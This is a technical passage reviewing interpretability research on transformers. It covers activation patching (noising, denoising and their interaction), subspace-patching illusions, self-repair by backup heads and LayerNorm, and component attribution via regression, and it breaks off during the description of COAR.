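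The names of the two effects can also mislead. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, and describe the latter as flowing exclusively through the component. It is pure in the sense that nothing else has changed from the corrupted run, but its size still depends on the corrupted prompt, since a different prompt would put the rest of the network in a different state. When Pearl introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, he defined it as the effect that Vaidvanathan and colleagues call pure. Both tests measure the component's effect in a particular context rather than in isolation, and INT is the difference in that effect between the two contexts.

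### The bypass in the residual stream

A component needs something to interact with, and in a transformer the residual stream always provides it. When a researcher patches an attention head, the stream that entered the layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads still reach later layers unpatched. When they patch an MLP layer, the stream that the layer adds its output to also reaches later layers unpatched. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this route around the component its bypass. The stream after a patch is therefore partly clean and partly corrupted, and later attention and MLP layers respond to the mixture. Only a patch of the entire stream, at every position, leaves no bypass. Both tests then swap one prompt's run for the other's, and INT is zero.

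Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in the bypass. If the rest of the network is smooth,

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the stream, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. The proof works as follows:

1. Let g(s, t) be the metric when the component has moved a fraction s of the way from its corrupted to its clean value, and the bypass a fraction t.
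2. The noising effect is the change in g as s goes from 0 to 1 with t = 1. The denoising effect is the same change with t = 0.
3. INT is therefore the amount by which that change itself changes as t goes from 0 to 1, which is the double integral of the mixed derivative of g.

Suppose a gated neuron outputs the product gu, where g goes from 1 on the corrupted prompt to 2 on the clean one, and u goes from 1 to 3. Noising g lowers the output from 6 to 3, an effect of 3. Denoising g raises it from 1 to 2, an effect of 1. INT is 2, which is the change in g times the change in u, because the mixed derivative of gu is 1.

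The formula shows that exact patching removes the main error of the gradient methods, ½δᵀHδ, in which the patched component's own change δ appears on both sides of H. INT combines that change with the change in everything around the component, and it stays in the result no matter how accurate the measurement is.

INT also can't exceed the product of the length of δ_M, the length of δ_B and the largest curvature in the parallelogram. INT is zero if the difference between the prompts doesn't affect the component or doesn't affect the bypass, or if the effects of the two simply add. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activation of each of six heads in GPT-2 small towards its corrupted value, the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

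### How often noising and denoising agree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues then used exact patches to compare the noising and denoising effects of every attention head on five sets of prompts. They tested three sizes of GPT-2 and models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The table shows the rank correlation between a head's average noising effect and its average denoising effect in GPT-2 small. A value of 1 means that both tests rank the heads in the same order.

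| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.996 |
| IOI, with the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | 0.513 |
| IOI, with three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The correlation for the last two tasks was even lower in larger models. GPT-2 medium had a correlation of only 0.15 on IOI, and GPT-2 XL had one of 0.10 on the greater-than task.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are. A corrupted prompt for subject–verb agreement changes one word from singular to plural or back, so the component and its bypass both move only a little. This explanation fits greater-than less well, because its corrupted prompts also change very little, replacing only the last two digits of a year with 01. However, the formula uses distances between activations, and the wording of the prompts is only a rough guide to these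 distances. A rank correlation also gives the many heads with effects near zero as much weight as the few strong ones, and a tiny INT is enough to reorder them. The low figures therefore don't prove that the tests give different results for the heads that matter, although on IOI the tests do differ for those heads.

INT is almost zero in most transformers compiled with Tracr, which turns short human-written programs into transformer weights. Researchers use these transformers to test circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is known. Of 129 compiled programs, 99 had an INT below 0.00001 in absolute value for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so most components have nothing to interact with. A method can therefore do well on these benchmarks without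 being tested on the interactions that occur in trained models.

### What each ranking misses

The IOI circuit is a useful test case because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the roles of its heads, partly by ablating them in groups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three unrelated names in the corrupted version. The table gives the results for eight heads, measured in logit difference. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from 0.

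| Head | Class | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
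| L4H11 | Previous Token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Noising understates the importance of the heads that copy the answer. L9H9 has by far the largest effect of any head when its clean output is added to the corrupted run, but removing that output from the clean run lowers the model's performance by only 0.294, because other heads partly compensate. Noising L9H6, the second-strongest Name Mover Head, even improves performance, so ranking heads by noising would place it among the most harmful. The same ranking moves the four backup heads that behave most like Name Mover Heads from ranks 4–12 down to 15–128.

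Denoising misses most of the early part of the circuit. Noising places all nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads among the top 26 heads, but denoising places only L5H5 there. L8H6, the most important head by noising, has almost no effect by denoising. These heads carry the signal that a name is repeated. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, and they don't contain "Mary" or "John", so restoring the signal can only shift attention between other names. That can hardly affect the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John". A Name Mover Head scores highly in the same setting because its clean output contains the right name.

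Using more similar prompts makes the noising and denoising rankings agree, but they can still omit parts of the circuit. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of replacing them, the noising ranking nearly matched the denoising ranking but left all four Induction Heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which had previously ranked second. The prompt still contains a repeated name after the swap, so the part of the circuit that detects repetition should change less. Agreement between noising and denoising may therefore only mean that a large part of the mechanism was unaffected by the change in prompt.

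### INT as a diagnostic

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report INT and not try to remove it. Ranking heads by denoising removes it, at the cost of losing a third of the IOI circuit. Fully controlling for interactions would require testing combinations of components, which is impractical in large models. They also point out that INT carries information of its own, since its sign and size roughly match the known roles of the heads:

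- Name Mover Heads and most of their backups have a negative INT.
- The heads that detect and pass on the repetition have a positive INT and a denoising effect near zero.
- The Negative Name Mover Heads have a positive INT and a clearly negative denoising effect.

The extra computation is modest, because each component needs two patched runs instead of one and all components share the two unpatched runs. But INT adds no information beyond the two effects it is calculated from, so a study that reports both noising and denoising has in effect already reported it.

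It is less clear how far INT can be trusted as a guide to a head's role. If a negative INT meant that a head stood in for the Name Mover Heads, ablating the Name Mover Heads should make that head more important. Ablating them barely changed the importance of three of the four backup heads that resemble Name Mover Heads, with a cross-interaction of at most 0.02. L10H2 has an INT of only −0.07, but its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2, with an INT of almost exactly zero, went from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. The sign of INT therefore didn't show which backup heads take over.

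The sign is ambiguous even where the relationship is simple. S-Inhibition Heads depend on the signal from the nine early heads, and all 36 cross-interactions between the two groups are negative, as in an AND unit. The harm done by the Negative Name Mover Heads also depends on the S-Inhibition Heads. Without L8H6, the effect of L10H7 halves from −1.25 to −0.62. Yet all eight cross-interactions between these two groups are positive, because halving a negative effect raises its value. Both the early heads and the Negative Name Mover Heads have a positive INT, so INT alone does not distinguish a helpful dependence from a harmful one.

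INT can also be zero when inputs interact. One example is a unit that computes (a AND b) OR (c AND d), with all four inputs at 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising a has no effect, because c and d keep the output at 1. Denoising a has no effect either, because b is still 0. INT for a is therefore 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. The same holds for the other three inputs, although the four together fully determine the output. Only patching two inputs at a time reveals the mechanism.

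Some of the 26 circuit heads interact strongly, but positive and negative interactions partly cancel, so the sum of the heads' individual effects is not far off. Their noising effects add up to 5.66, about a fifth more than the 4.75 drop in logit difference from ablating them together. Interactions between the circuit and the heads outside it don't cancel. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so that earlier result isn't an artefact of averaging.

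The clear pattern of INT values on IOI may not carry over to other behaviours. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could interpret the values because earlier work had already sorted the heads by function, and because GPT-2 small does this task with fairly distinct groups of heads. They acknowledge that where a function is spread across many components, INT would mix several relationships. The denoising effect also varies a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation across prompts is larger than its average.

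### Redundant causes

Philosophers studying causation met the same difficulty long before it came up in neural networks. On the counterfactual theory, associated with David Lewis, C causes E if E would not have happened without C. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) takes two standard objections to this theory and applies them to patching. In one, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw and also without Billy's, so the theory implies that neither throw caused it to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the inputs of the OR unit are an example.

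In the second case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Backup heads are an example, since they contribute fully only when the main heads fail. Mueller writes that ablation would find the main cause but miss the backup unless the researcher ablated the main cause first. But ablation finds the main cause only if the backup doesn't fully compensate. If Billy's rock always breaks the bottle when Suzy's misses, the bottle still breaks without her throw. In practice, ablation usually still detects the main heads because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, backups tend to compensate only in part.

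Mueller recommends both ablating a component when it is active and injecting a high activation when it is not. A component counts as a cause if either intervention changes the behaviour. This generalises noising and denoising beyond matched prompts, and it detects the inputs of both the AND unit and the OR unit. It would still miss all four inputs of the combined unit above.

Testing components one at a time can miss redundant ones. Mueller argues that this matters because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the omissions systematic. Effects are a matter of degree, but this does not help much because researchers usually apply a threshold to decide which components belong to a circuit.

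Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add, so each one remains detectable. Vaidvanathan and colleagues later found a case between simple addition and overdetermination, in GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. Ablating the second MLP layer lowered the metric by 0.374 and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum. The two layers partly compensate for each other, but a search that tested one layer at a time would have found both.

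A component can also go undetected because its effects cancel out. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, a patching experiment that measures only the final output can give an early component a score of zero, even if that component strongly affects an intermediate one.

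Mueller found that a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M was missing early components. It contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" but no earlier features leading to it. When he used that feature's activation as the metric, he found earlier features, including some for specific numbers and some for increasing sequences. But such a search also finds features of little general interest, such as one for numbers inside citations.

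### Patching part of a component

A head or an MLP layer usually carries several kinds of information at once, so researchers often patch only one direction in its activation. If v is a vector of length 1, and p and p′ are the lengths of the current and replacement activations along v, then

patched activation = current activation + (p′ − p) v.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction for which this patch changes the output as intended. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the patch can work even if the direction played no part in the original computation.

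They built a toy network to show how, and Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, worked through its numbers. The network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

- The first unit has the value x, but its output weight is 0. It is disconnected.
- The second unit is always 0, but its output weight is 2. It is dormant.
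- The third unit has the value x and an output weight of 1. It does all the work.

Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, on an input of 1 with the activation from an input of 5 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although the patch doesn't change the third unit, which normally determines the output. Along the patched direction, the two inputs differ only because of the disconnected unit, but the patch also activates the dormant unit, which changes the output.

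This network is entirely linear, so interactions do not cause the failure. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. Patching along both has no effect, which is the sum of the two separate effects. Makelov and colleagues give a similar description, in which a component contains two subspaces whose effects normally cancel and the patch separates them. Effects can therefore add up exactly and still be misleading about what a network does on real inputs.

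MLP layers have room for many such directions. GPT-2 small's MLP layers map 3,072 neurons to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. On the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although the layer as a whole contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They expect a similar direction in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the stream, and they find it implausible that all these layers really represent the information.

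The same argument applies to model editing, because Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to the kind of weight edit ROME makes. Such an edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the edited layer stored the fact. This may be why other researchers found that edits succeed even in layers where tracing had not located the fact.

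Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, object to calling this an illusion. They see it as a discovery about how the network represents information, and they expect it to be common because activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore. They also criticise Makelov and colleagues' test for illusions, which removes the part of a direction that the output weights ignore and checks whether the patch still works. They calculate that in the toy network even the third unit's direction, which is the correct answer, keeps only 20% of its effect, so the test would reject it.

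This calculation depends on whether the direction is rescaled after the ignored part is removed. The remaining direction has a length of only 0.45, while the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Rescaling restores the full effect, and the output becomes 5 again, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. But the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct direction does. The test therefore fails to separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. This supports the objection of Wu and colleagues, even though their explanation of the rescaling is wrong.

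They also consider the evidence from real models weak. For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may not work for any other pair. On IOI, patching the MLP direction produced the intended name on at most 4.2% of prompts, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. However, the same patch removed 46.7% of the logit difference, which was almost never enough to change which name came first. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such all-or-nothing metrics can make components that do contribute look unimportant.

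The reply contains a similar case. A direction in the combined attention output of layer 8 gave the intended answer on about 48% of prompts, but a direction in any single head of that layer did so on 0%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across the heads and may emerge only when they act together. But Vaidvanathan and colleagues find that noising L8H6 alone lowers the logit difference by 1.21, and noising L8H10 alone lowers it by 0.96, so single heads in that layer do matter. The 0% results may mean only that no single head shifts the logits far enough to change the answer.

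## Why can removing an important component change so little?

Noising L9H9, the strongest Name Mover Head in GPT-2 small, lowers the logit difference far less than denoising the head raises it. Self-repair partly explains this. After an ablation, later components change their outputs in ways that partly make up for the loss.

### Measuring repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablate a head and compare two changes:

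self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect on it.

Suppose a head's output directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, which is its direct effect. A researcher replaces this output with the head's output on unrelated text, which adds almost nothing to that logit. If the rest of the network contributed the same as before, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has contributed an extra 0.3, which is the self-repair.

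Self-repair can exceed the direct effect, in which case ablating the head improves the prediction. It can also be negative, because later components may depend on the head and do worse without it. The score is the net result, so a repair of 0.5 and damage of 0.2 elsewhere would also give 0.3.

### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found the effect when they ablated the three Name Mover Heads of GPT-2 small. Other heads then pushed the output more strongly towards the right name, and the researchers labelled eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads. The Negative Name Mover Heads also pushed less strongly against the right name.

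Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, later measured how the direct contributions shift when the three heads' outputs are set to zero.

| Source | Intact model | Name Mover Heads ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Mover Heads | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 Backup Name Mover Heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

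The removed heads contributed almost all of the model's logit difference, but removing them reduces it by only 11%. The eight backups supply slightly less than half of the compensation. The other heads supply the rest, because their combined effect changes from lowering the logit difference to raising it. The Negative Name Mover Heads probably account for much of this change.

### The Hydra effect

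Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so could train it to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, trained without dropout. The test used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

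"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output at the last token with its outputs on 15 other prompts. It compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the total effect of ablating that layer. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes a layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

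In examples from McGrath and colleagues, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. In the intact model, late MLP layers lowered the logit of the top answer, which the researchers call erasure. These layers lowered it less once the attention layer that had raised it was ablated.

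McGrath and colleagues measured the later layers' total response to an ablation by adding up the changes in their direct effects. When they ablated attention layer 23, a straight-line fit to that layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in this sum. Compensation was strongest when they ablated middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Most of the compensation came from attention layers when they ablated early layers, while almost all of it came from the erasing MLPs when they ablated layer 23.

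Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would favor networks that still work without them.

### Single heads on ordinary text

These experiments used narrow sets of prompts, and the Chinchilla study removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the Pile for Pythia-1B. They replaced each head's output with its output on other text and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. In several model families, the rest of the model partly compensated for the loss of many later-layer heads.

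Self-repair varied a lot around the average. In Pythia-410M, the same head could be barely repaired on one token and more than fully repaired on another. For some heads, including L20H14, which has a significant direct effect, the direct effect did not clearly predict the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair probably has no single explanation, and they describe two mechanisms that each account for part of it.

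One is the final LayerNorm. If S is its scale before the ablation and S′ its scale afterwards, and no later head or MLP layer responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Removing a head whose output points in broadly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream shortens the stream, so S′ is smaller than S and the remaining contributions are scaled up. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the loss of the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, even if no other component changes its output.

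Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They estimate that LayerNorm repairs an average of about 30% of a head's direct effect across models.

They acknowledge that this figure is only a rough guide. To avoid extreme ratios, they limited the share on each token to between 0% and 100%. This removes negative values, so even random variation around zero would produce a positive average. Elsewhere, they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair rather than of the direct effect. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and a repair of 0.3, LayerNorm would supply 0.15 if the 30% is a share of the direct effect, and 0.09 if it is a share of the repair.

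### Anti-erasure neurons

The other mechanism is anti-erasure, the weakening of erasure after an ablation. Suppose component P adds 1 to a logit, and a later component N reacts to P's output by subtracting 0.7, for a total of 0.3. Ablating P removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3 rather than 1. The difference of 0.7 counts as self-repair, although it comes only from N no longer subtracting.

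Rushing and Nanda traced this behaviour to individual neurons. They ablated L10H11, a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and selected the neuron that repaired the most on each token. Some repair was bound to appear because they chose the largest change among 3,072 neurons. But most of the selected neurons had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation, as the erasure account predicts.

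A few neurons often account for much of the repair. On over 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, the top neuron in a layer of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible vary with the text. For head L10H11, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

Rushing and Nanda do not estimate what share of the total repair comes from anti-erasure. They suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change slightly after an ablation, in directions that largely cancel. The repairs from the neurons that contribute most can therefore add up to more than the total repair, so any percentage would depend on the number of neurons counted.

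### Finding the components that take over

Gong and colleagues developed a systematic search for backups, conditional co-ablation (CoAx). The researcher supplies a set S of primary components, and every other component u gets the score

score of u = size of u's effect with S ablated − size of u's effect with S intact.

The measure of size is how unevenly ablating u shifts the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. A shift common to all logits counts as zero. For the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the Name Mover Heads, the search takes 283 ablated runs per prompt and no gradients.

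Gong and colleagues prove that some search of this kind is needed. In the intact model, a perfect backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a head that does nothing, so no score based only on these measurements can distinguish them.

On the IOI task, a randomly chosen backup scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best gradient method on the intact model and 60.3% for single ablations. Ablating other sets of three heads, matched in layer and in damage to the output, reduced the 94.1% to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed. The ranking is less accurate at the top, where only four of the eight backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads.

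This test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by how they respond to the same ablation. Gong and colleagues therefore chose a second set of five likely backups using attention patterns and direct contributions from the intact model alone. CoAx ranked these correctly 98.3% of the time, compared with 44.4% for single ablations.

The next table compares the separate and joint effects on the logit difference.

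| Ablated heads | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Mover Heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 Backup Name Mover Heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

For a random set of heads of the same size, the individual effects roughly added up to the effect of removing the whole set. The effects also nearly add up within each group, but there is a large interaction between the groups. Removing both groups lowers the logit difference by 0.72 more than the sum of the effects of removing each group separately. About half of the original logit difference of 2.57 still remains, so the model has other ways of getting the answer besides these eleven heads.

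The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The CoAx score correlated positively with the repair that each head carried in eleven of twelve tests, which covered four types of head in GPT-2 small, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues ablated four induction heads together with ten heads that CoAx selected. This always did more damage than ablating the induction heads with ten random heads, but ranking heads by single ablations did better than CoAx in three of the models.

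### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that later units already respond to the signal in the intact model, many of them by opposing it, and that an ablation switches nothing on. In their account, weakening the signal weakens this opposition in proportion, which looks like a rescue in an experiment that only compares "present" with "removed".

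Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, had to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, the researchers identified a "core" of one or two MLP neurons. Replacing these neurons' values with the ones they take on the partner statement lowered the margin in favour of the right verdict by 53% to 57%.

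They describe any change to a core neuron by a dose λ. If the neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, then

activation at dose λ = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2.

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it has the same value on both statements, and at λ = −1 it has the value it normally takes on the other statement in the pair. Suppose the neuron's value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Zero ablation then corresponds to λ = −2 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles it. On the false statement it corresponds to λ = +2, which doubles the signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation is close to λ = 0 on average, but λ can be very far from 0 for a pair whose two values are nearly equal.

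To measure how much a later unit r contributes at a given dose, they do the following:

1. Run the model on a statement with the core at dose λ and record the verdict margin.
2. Run it on the partner statement with the core at the same dose, and save r's activation.
3. Repeat the run from step 1 with r set to the saved activation.
4. Take the fall in the margin as r's contribution, E_r(λ).

Ahmad and colleagues claim that this contribution follows a straight line (an affine law),

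E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r is what r contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ_r is the strength of its response to the core. They fit separate values of own_r for true and false statements but a single γ_r. They call a unit with a negative γ_r a counterweight and one with a positive γ_r a relay.

One counterweight neuron in Qwen contributes −5.7 in the intact model and −1.0 at λ = −1, summed over a true statement and its false partner. If its contribution changes linearly with λ, it is about −3.4 at λ = 0, where the core's signal is removed. Removing that signal would recover about 2.4 of the margin through this neuron, even though the neuron's contribution would still count against the right verdict.

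Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units and found that 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions may not be typical, because the units were selected for having weights that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The researchers fitted each unit's line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the unit's contributions at ±½. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model, with a median error of at most 9% of each unit's range.

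The law applies only for λ between −1 and 1, where the core's activations stay within their natural range. Outside that range, the response levels off. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, most of the counterweights that eventually support the right verdict do so only at λ = −3 or below, outside the range in which Ahmad and colleagues say the law holds.

### Does anything switch on?

McGrath and colleagues had already described the two possibilities with a toy model. An early component writes x. A later component either always writes −x, or writes nothing until x changes and then writes a full replacement. In both cases, removing x leaves the output unchanged.

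An interaction like the one Gong and colleagues found could also arise from a backup that responds linearly, without anything switching on. Suppose a main head writes 1 and a backup writes 0.8 minus 0.7 times whatever the main head writes, or 0.1 in the intact model. Removing the main head lowers the total from 1.1 to 0.8, and removing the backup lowers it to 1.0, so the separate effects are 0.3 and 0.1. Removing both lowers the total by 1.1, which is 0.7 more than the sum of the separate effects. This interaction equals the amount of the repair. The backup's own effect also grows from 0.1 to 0.8 once the main head is removed, which is the kind of change CoAx is used to detect. The interaction arises because overwriting the backup also cuts off the main head's influence through it.

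Partial reductions in the signal are more informative, because a backup with a threshold should do nothing until the signal is weak enough and then respond strongly, while a standing response should grow evenly as the signal weakens. Gong and colleagues scaled down the Name Mover Heads in steps. At each step, they measured how much ablating a single backup lowered the logit difference, and averaged the result over the eight backups.

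| Fraction of Name Mover output removed | Average effect of ablating one backup |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 |
| 0.25 | 0.062 |
| 0.50 | 0.076 |
| 0.75 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.104 |

The growth is almost perfectly even, so this experiment supports a proportional response. But the backups already help a little in the intact model, so "helping less while the Name Mover Heads are active" describes them better than "opposition". Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten IOI heads their intervention could reach follow the straight-line law, all with negative slopes. A negative slope means only that a unit contributes more as the signal weakens, so it is compatible with both opposition and helping less.

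Rushing and Nanda suggest that this could happen because several heads can do the same job and the earliest one leaves a signal that the job is done. When they gave the Backup Name Mover Heads the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads normally read, the backups started copying names too. They also found a head in GPT-2 medium that writes less towards the right token in proportion to how much of its own output is added to its input. But induction and previous-token heads do not seem to be repaired, so the idea may apply only to some tasks.

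Both studies report averages over prompts, and a straight line on average doesn't rule out sudden switching on individual prompts. If each prompt had its own threshold, and the thresholds were spread evenly, the average would also rise evenly. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that other smooth curves could fit the results from their five doses.

Some responses also combine less simply than a fixed coefficient suggests. In Mistral, changing both core neurons together at low doses shifted the later units by more than the sum of the separate shifts. In Gemma, at λ = −1, the joint shift was 0.43, slightly less than the sum of the separate shifts, 0.34 and 0.13.

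The two studies also differ too much for a direct comparison. One sets the outputs of whole attention heads to zero on the IOI task, while the other mostly moves single neurons towards their opposite values on a true-or-false task. The kind of ablation matters even within IOI. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from prompts with unrelated names, rather than zeros, three of the four backup heads most similar to Name Mover Heads hardly gained importance.

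### How much of the repair is normalisation?

The estimates for normalisation also measure different things.

| Study | Intervention | Share due to normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Replace one head's output with its output on other text | About 30% of the head's direct effect |
| Gong and colleagues | Set three heads to zero | About 20% of the growth in the backups' CoAx scores |
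| Ahmad and colleagues | Move the core neurons towards their partner values | At most 4.5% of the change in later units' contributions |

Ahmad and colleagues present their result as evidence against LayerNorm as an explanation, but we should expect a low figure from their experiment. Swapping one natural value of a neuron for another doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, whereas removing a head's output usually does. They also measure a difference between logits, and a 2% increase in scale adds only about 0.05 to a logit difference of 2.57, compared with 0.3 to a single logit of 15.

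Gong and colleagues got their figure by holding the scale of every LayerNorm at its value in the intact model. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the other heads' average growth fell from about zero to below zero. So most of the repair by backups in this circuit does not depend on normalisation. Rushing and Nanda's larger share may still hold for other heads on ordinary text, particularly in the last layers, where little besides normalisation can respond.

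### Crediting a component that others can replace

In the intact model, the Name Mover Heads directly contribute 2.52 to the logit difference, but ablating only these heads lowers it by just 0.28. McGrath and colleagues ask whether credit belongs only to the layer that acts or also to the layers that would compensate if it were removed, and they leave the question open.

When one component erases part of another's output, the sum of their separate effects can have the wrong sign. In the example with P and N, ablating P lowers the logit by 0.3 and ablating N raises it by 0.7, so their separate effects are +0.3 and −0.7. These sum to −0.4, which suggests that the pair lowers the logit, but removing both also lowers it by 0.3. The mismatch arises because N gets a large negative score for a response that exists only because of P.

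Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits, which only requires separating important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, so hiding part of an effect seldom changes whether a component is classed as important. But self-repair can also cancel the whole effect or overcompensate, as when noising the Name Mover Head L9H6 improved performance.

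Self-repair also matters to someone who wants to disable a behaviour. If ablating a component has little effect, the component may do little, or others may make up for its absence. On the IOI task, ablating all three Name Mover Heads together would remove only 11% of the logit difference. Ablating the eight backup heads as well would remove 51%.

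## How well can a plain sum predict the removal of many components?

Although the effects of the Name Mover Heads and their backups don't add up, those of the same number of randomly chosen heads roughly do. If this is typical, one number per component is enough to predict the result of most combined ablations. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) tested this in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* by dividing networks into thousands of components and removing hundreds or thousands at a time.

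### One score per component

Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), gives every component i a score s_i for a particular input and predicts

output = b + sum of s_i over the components that remain,

where b is a constant. Removing a set of components should therefore lower the output by the sum of their scores. COAR does not measure the scores by removing one component at a time. It fits them to the results of many combined ablations:

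1. Pick a random subset that contains a fixed share of the components, and set their parameters to zero.
2. Run the damaged network on the input and record the output.
3. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with new subsets.
4. Use linear regression to find the scores and the constant b that best fit the recorded outputs.
5. Draw further random subsets, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

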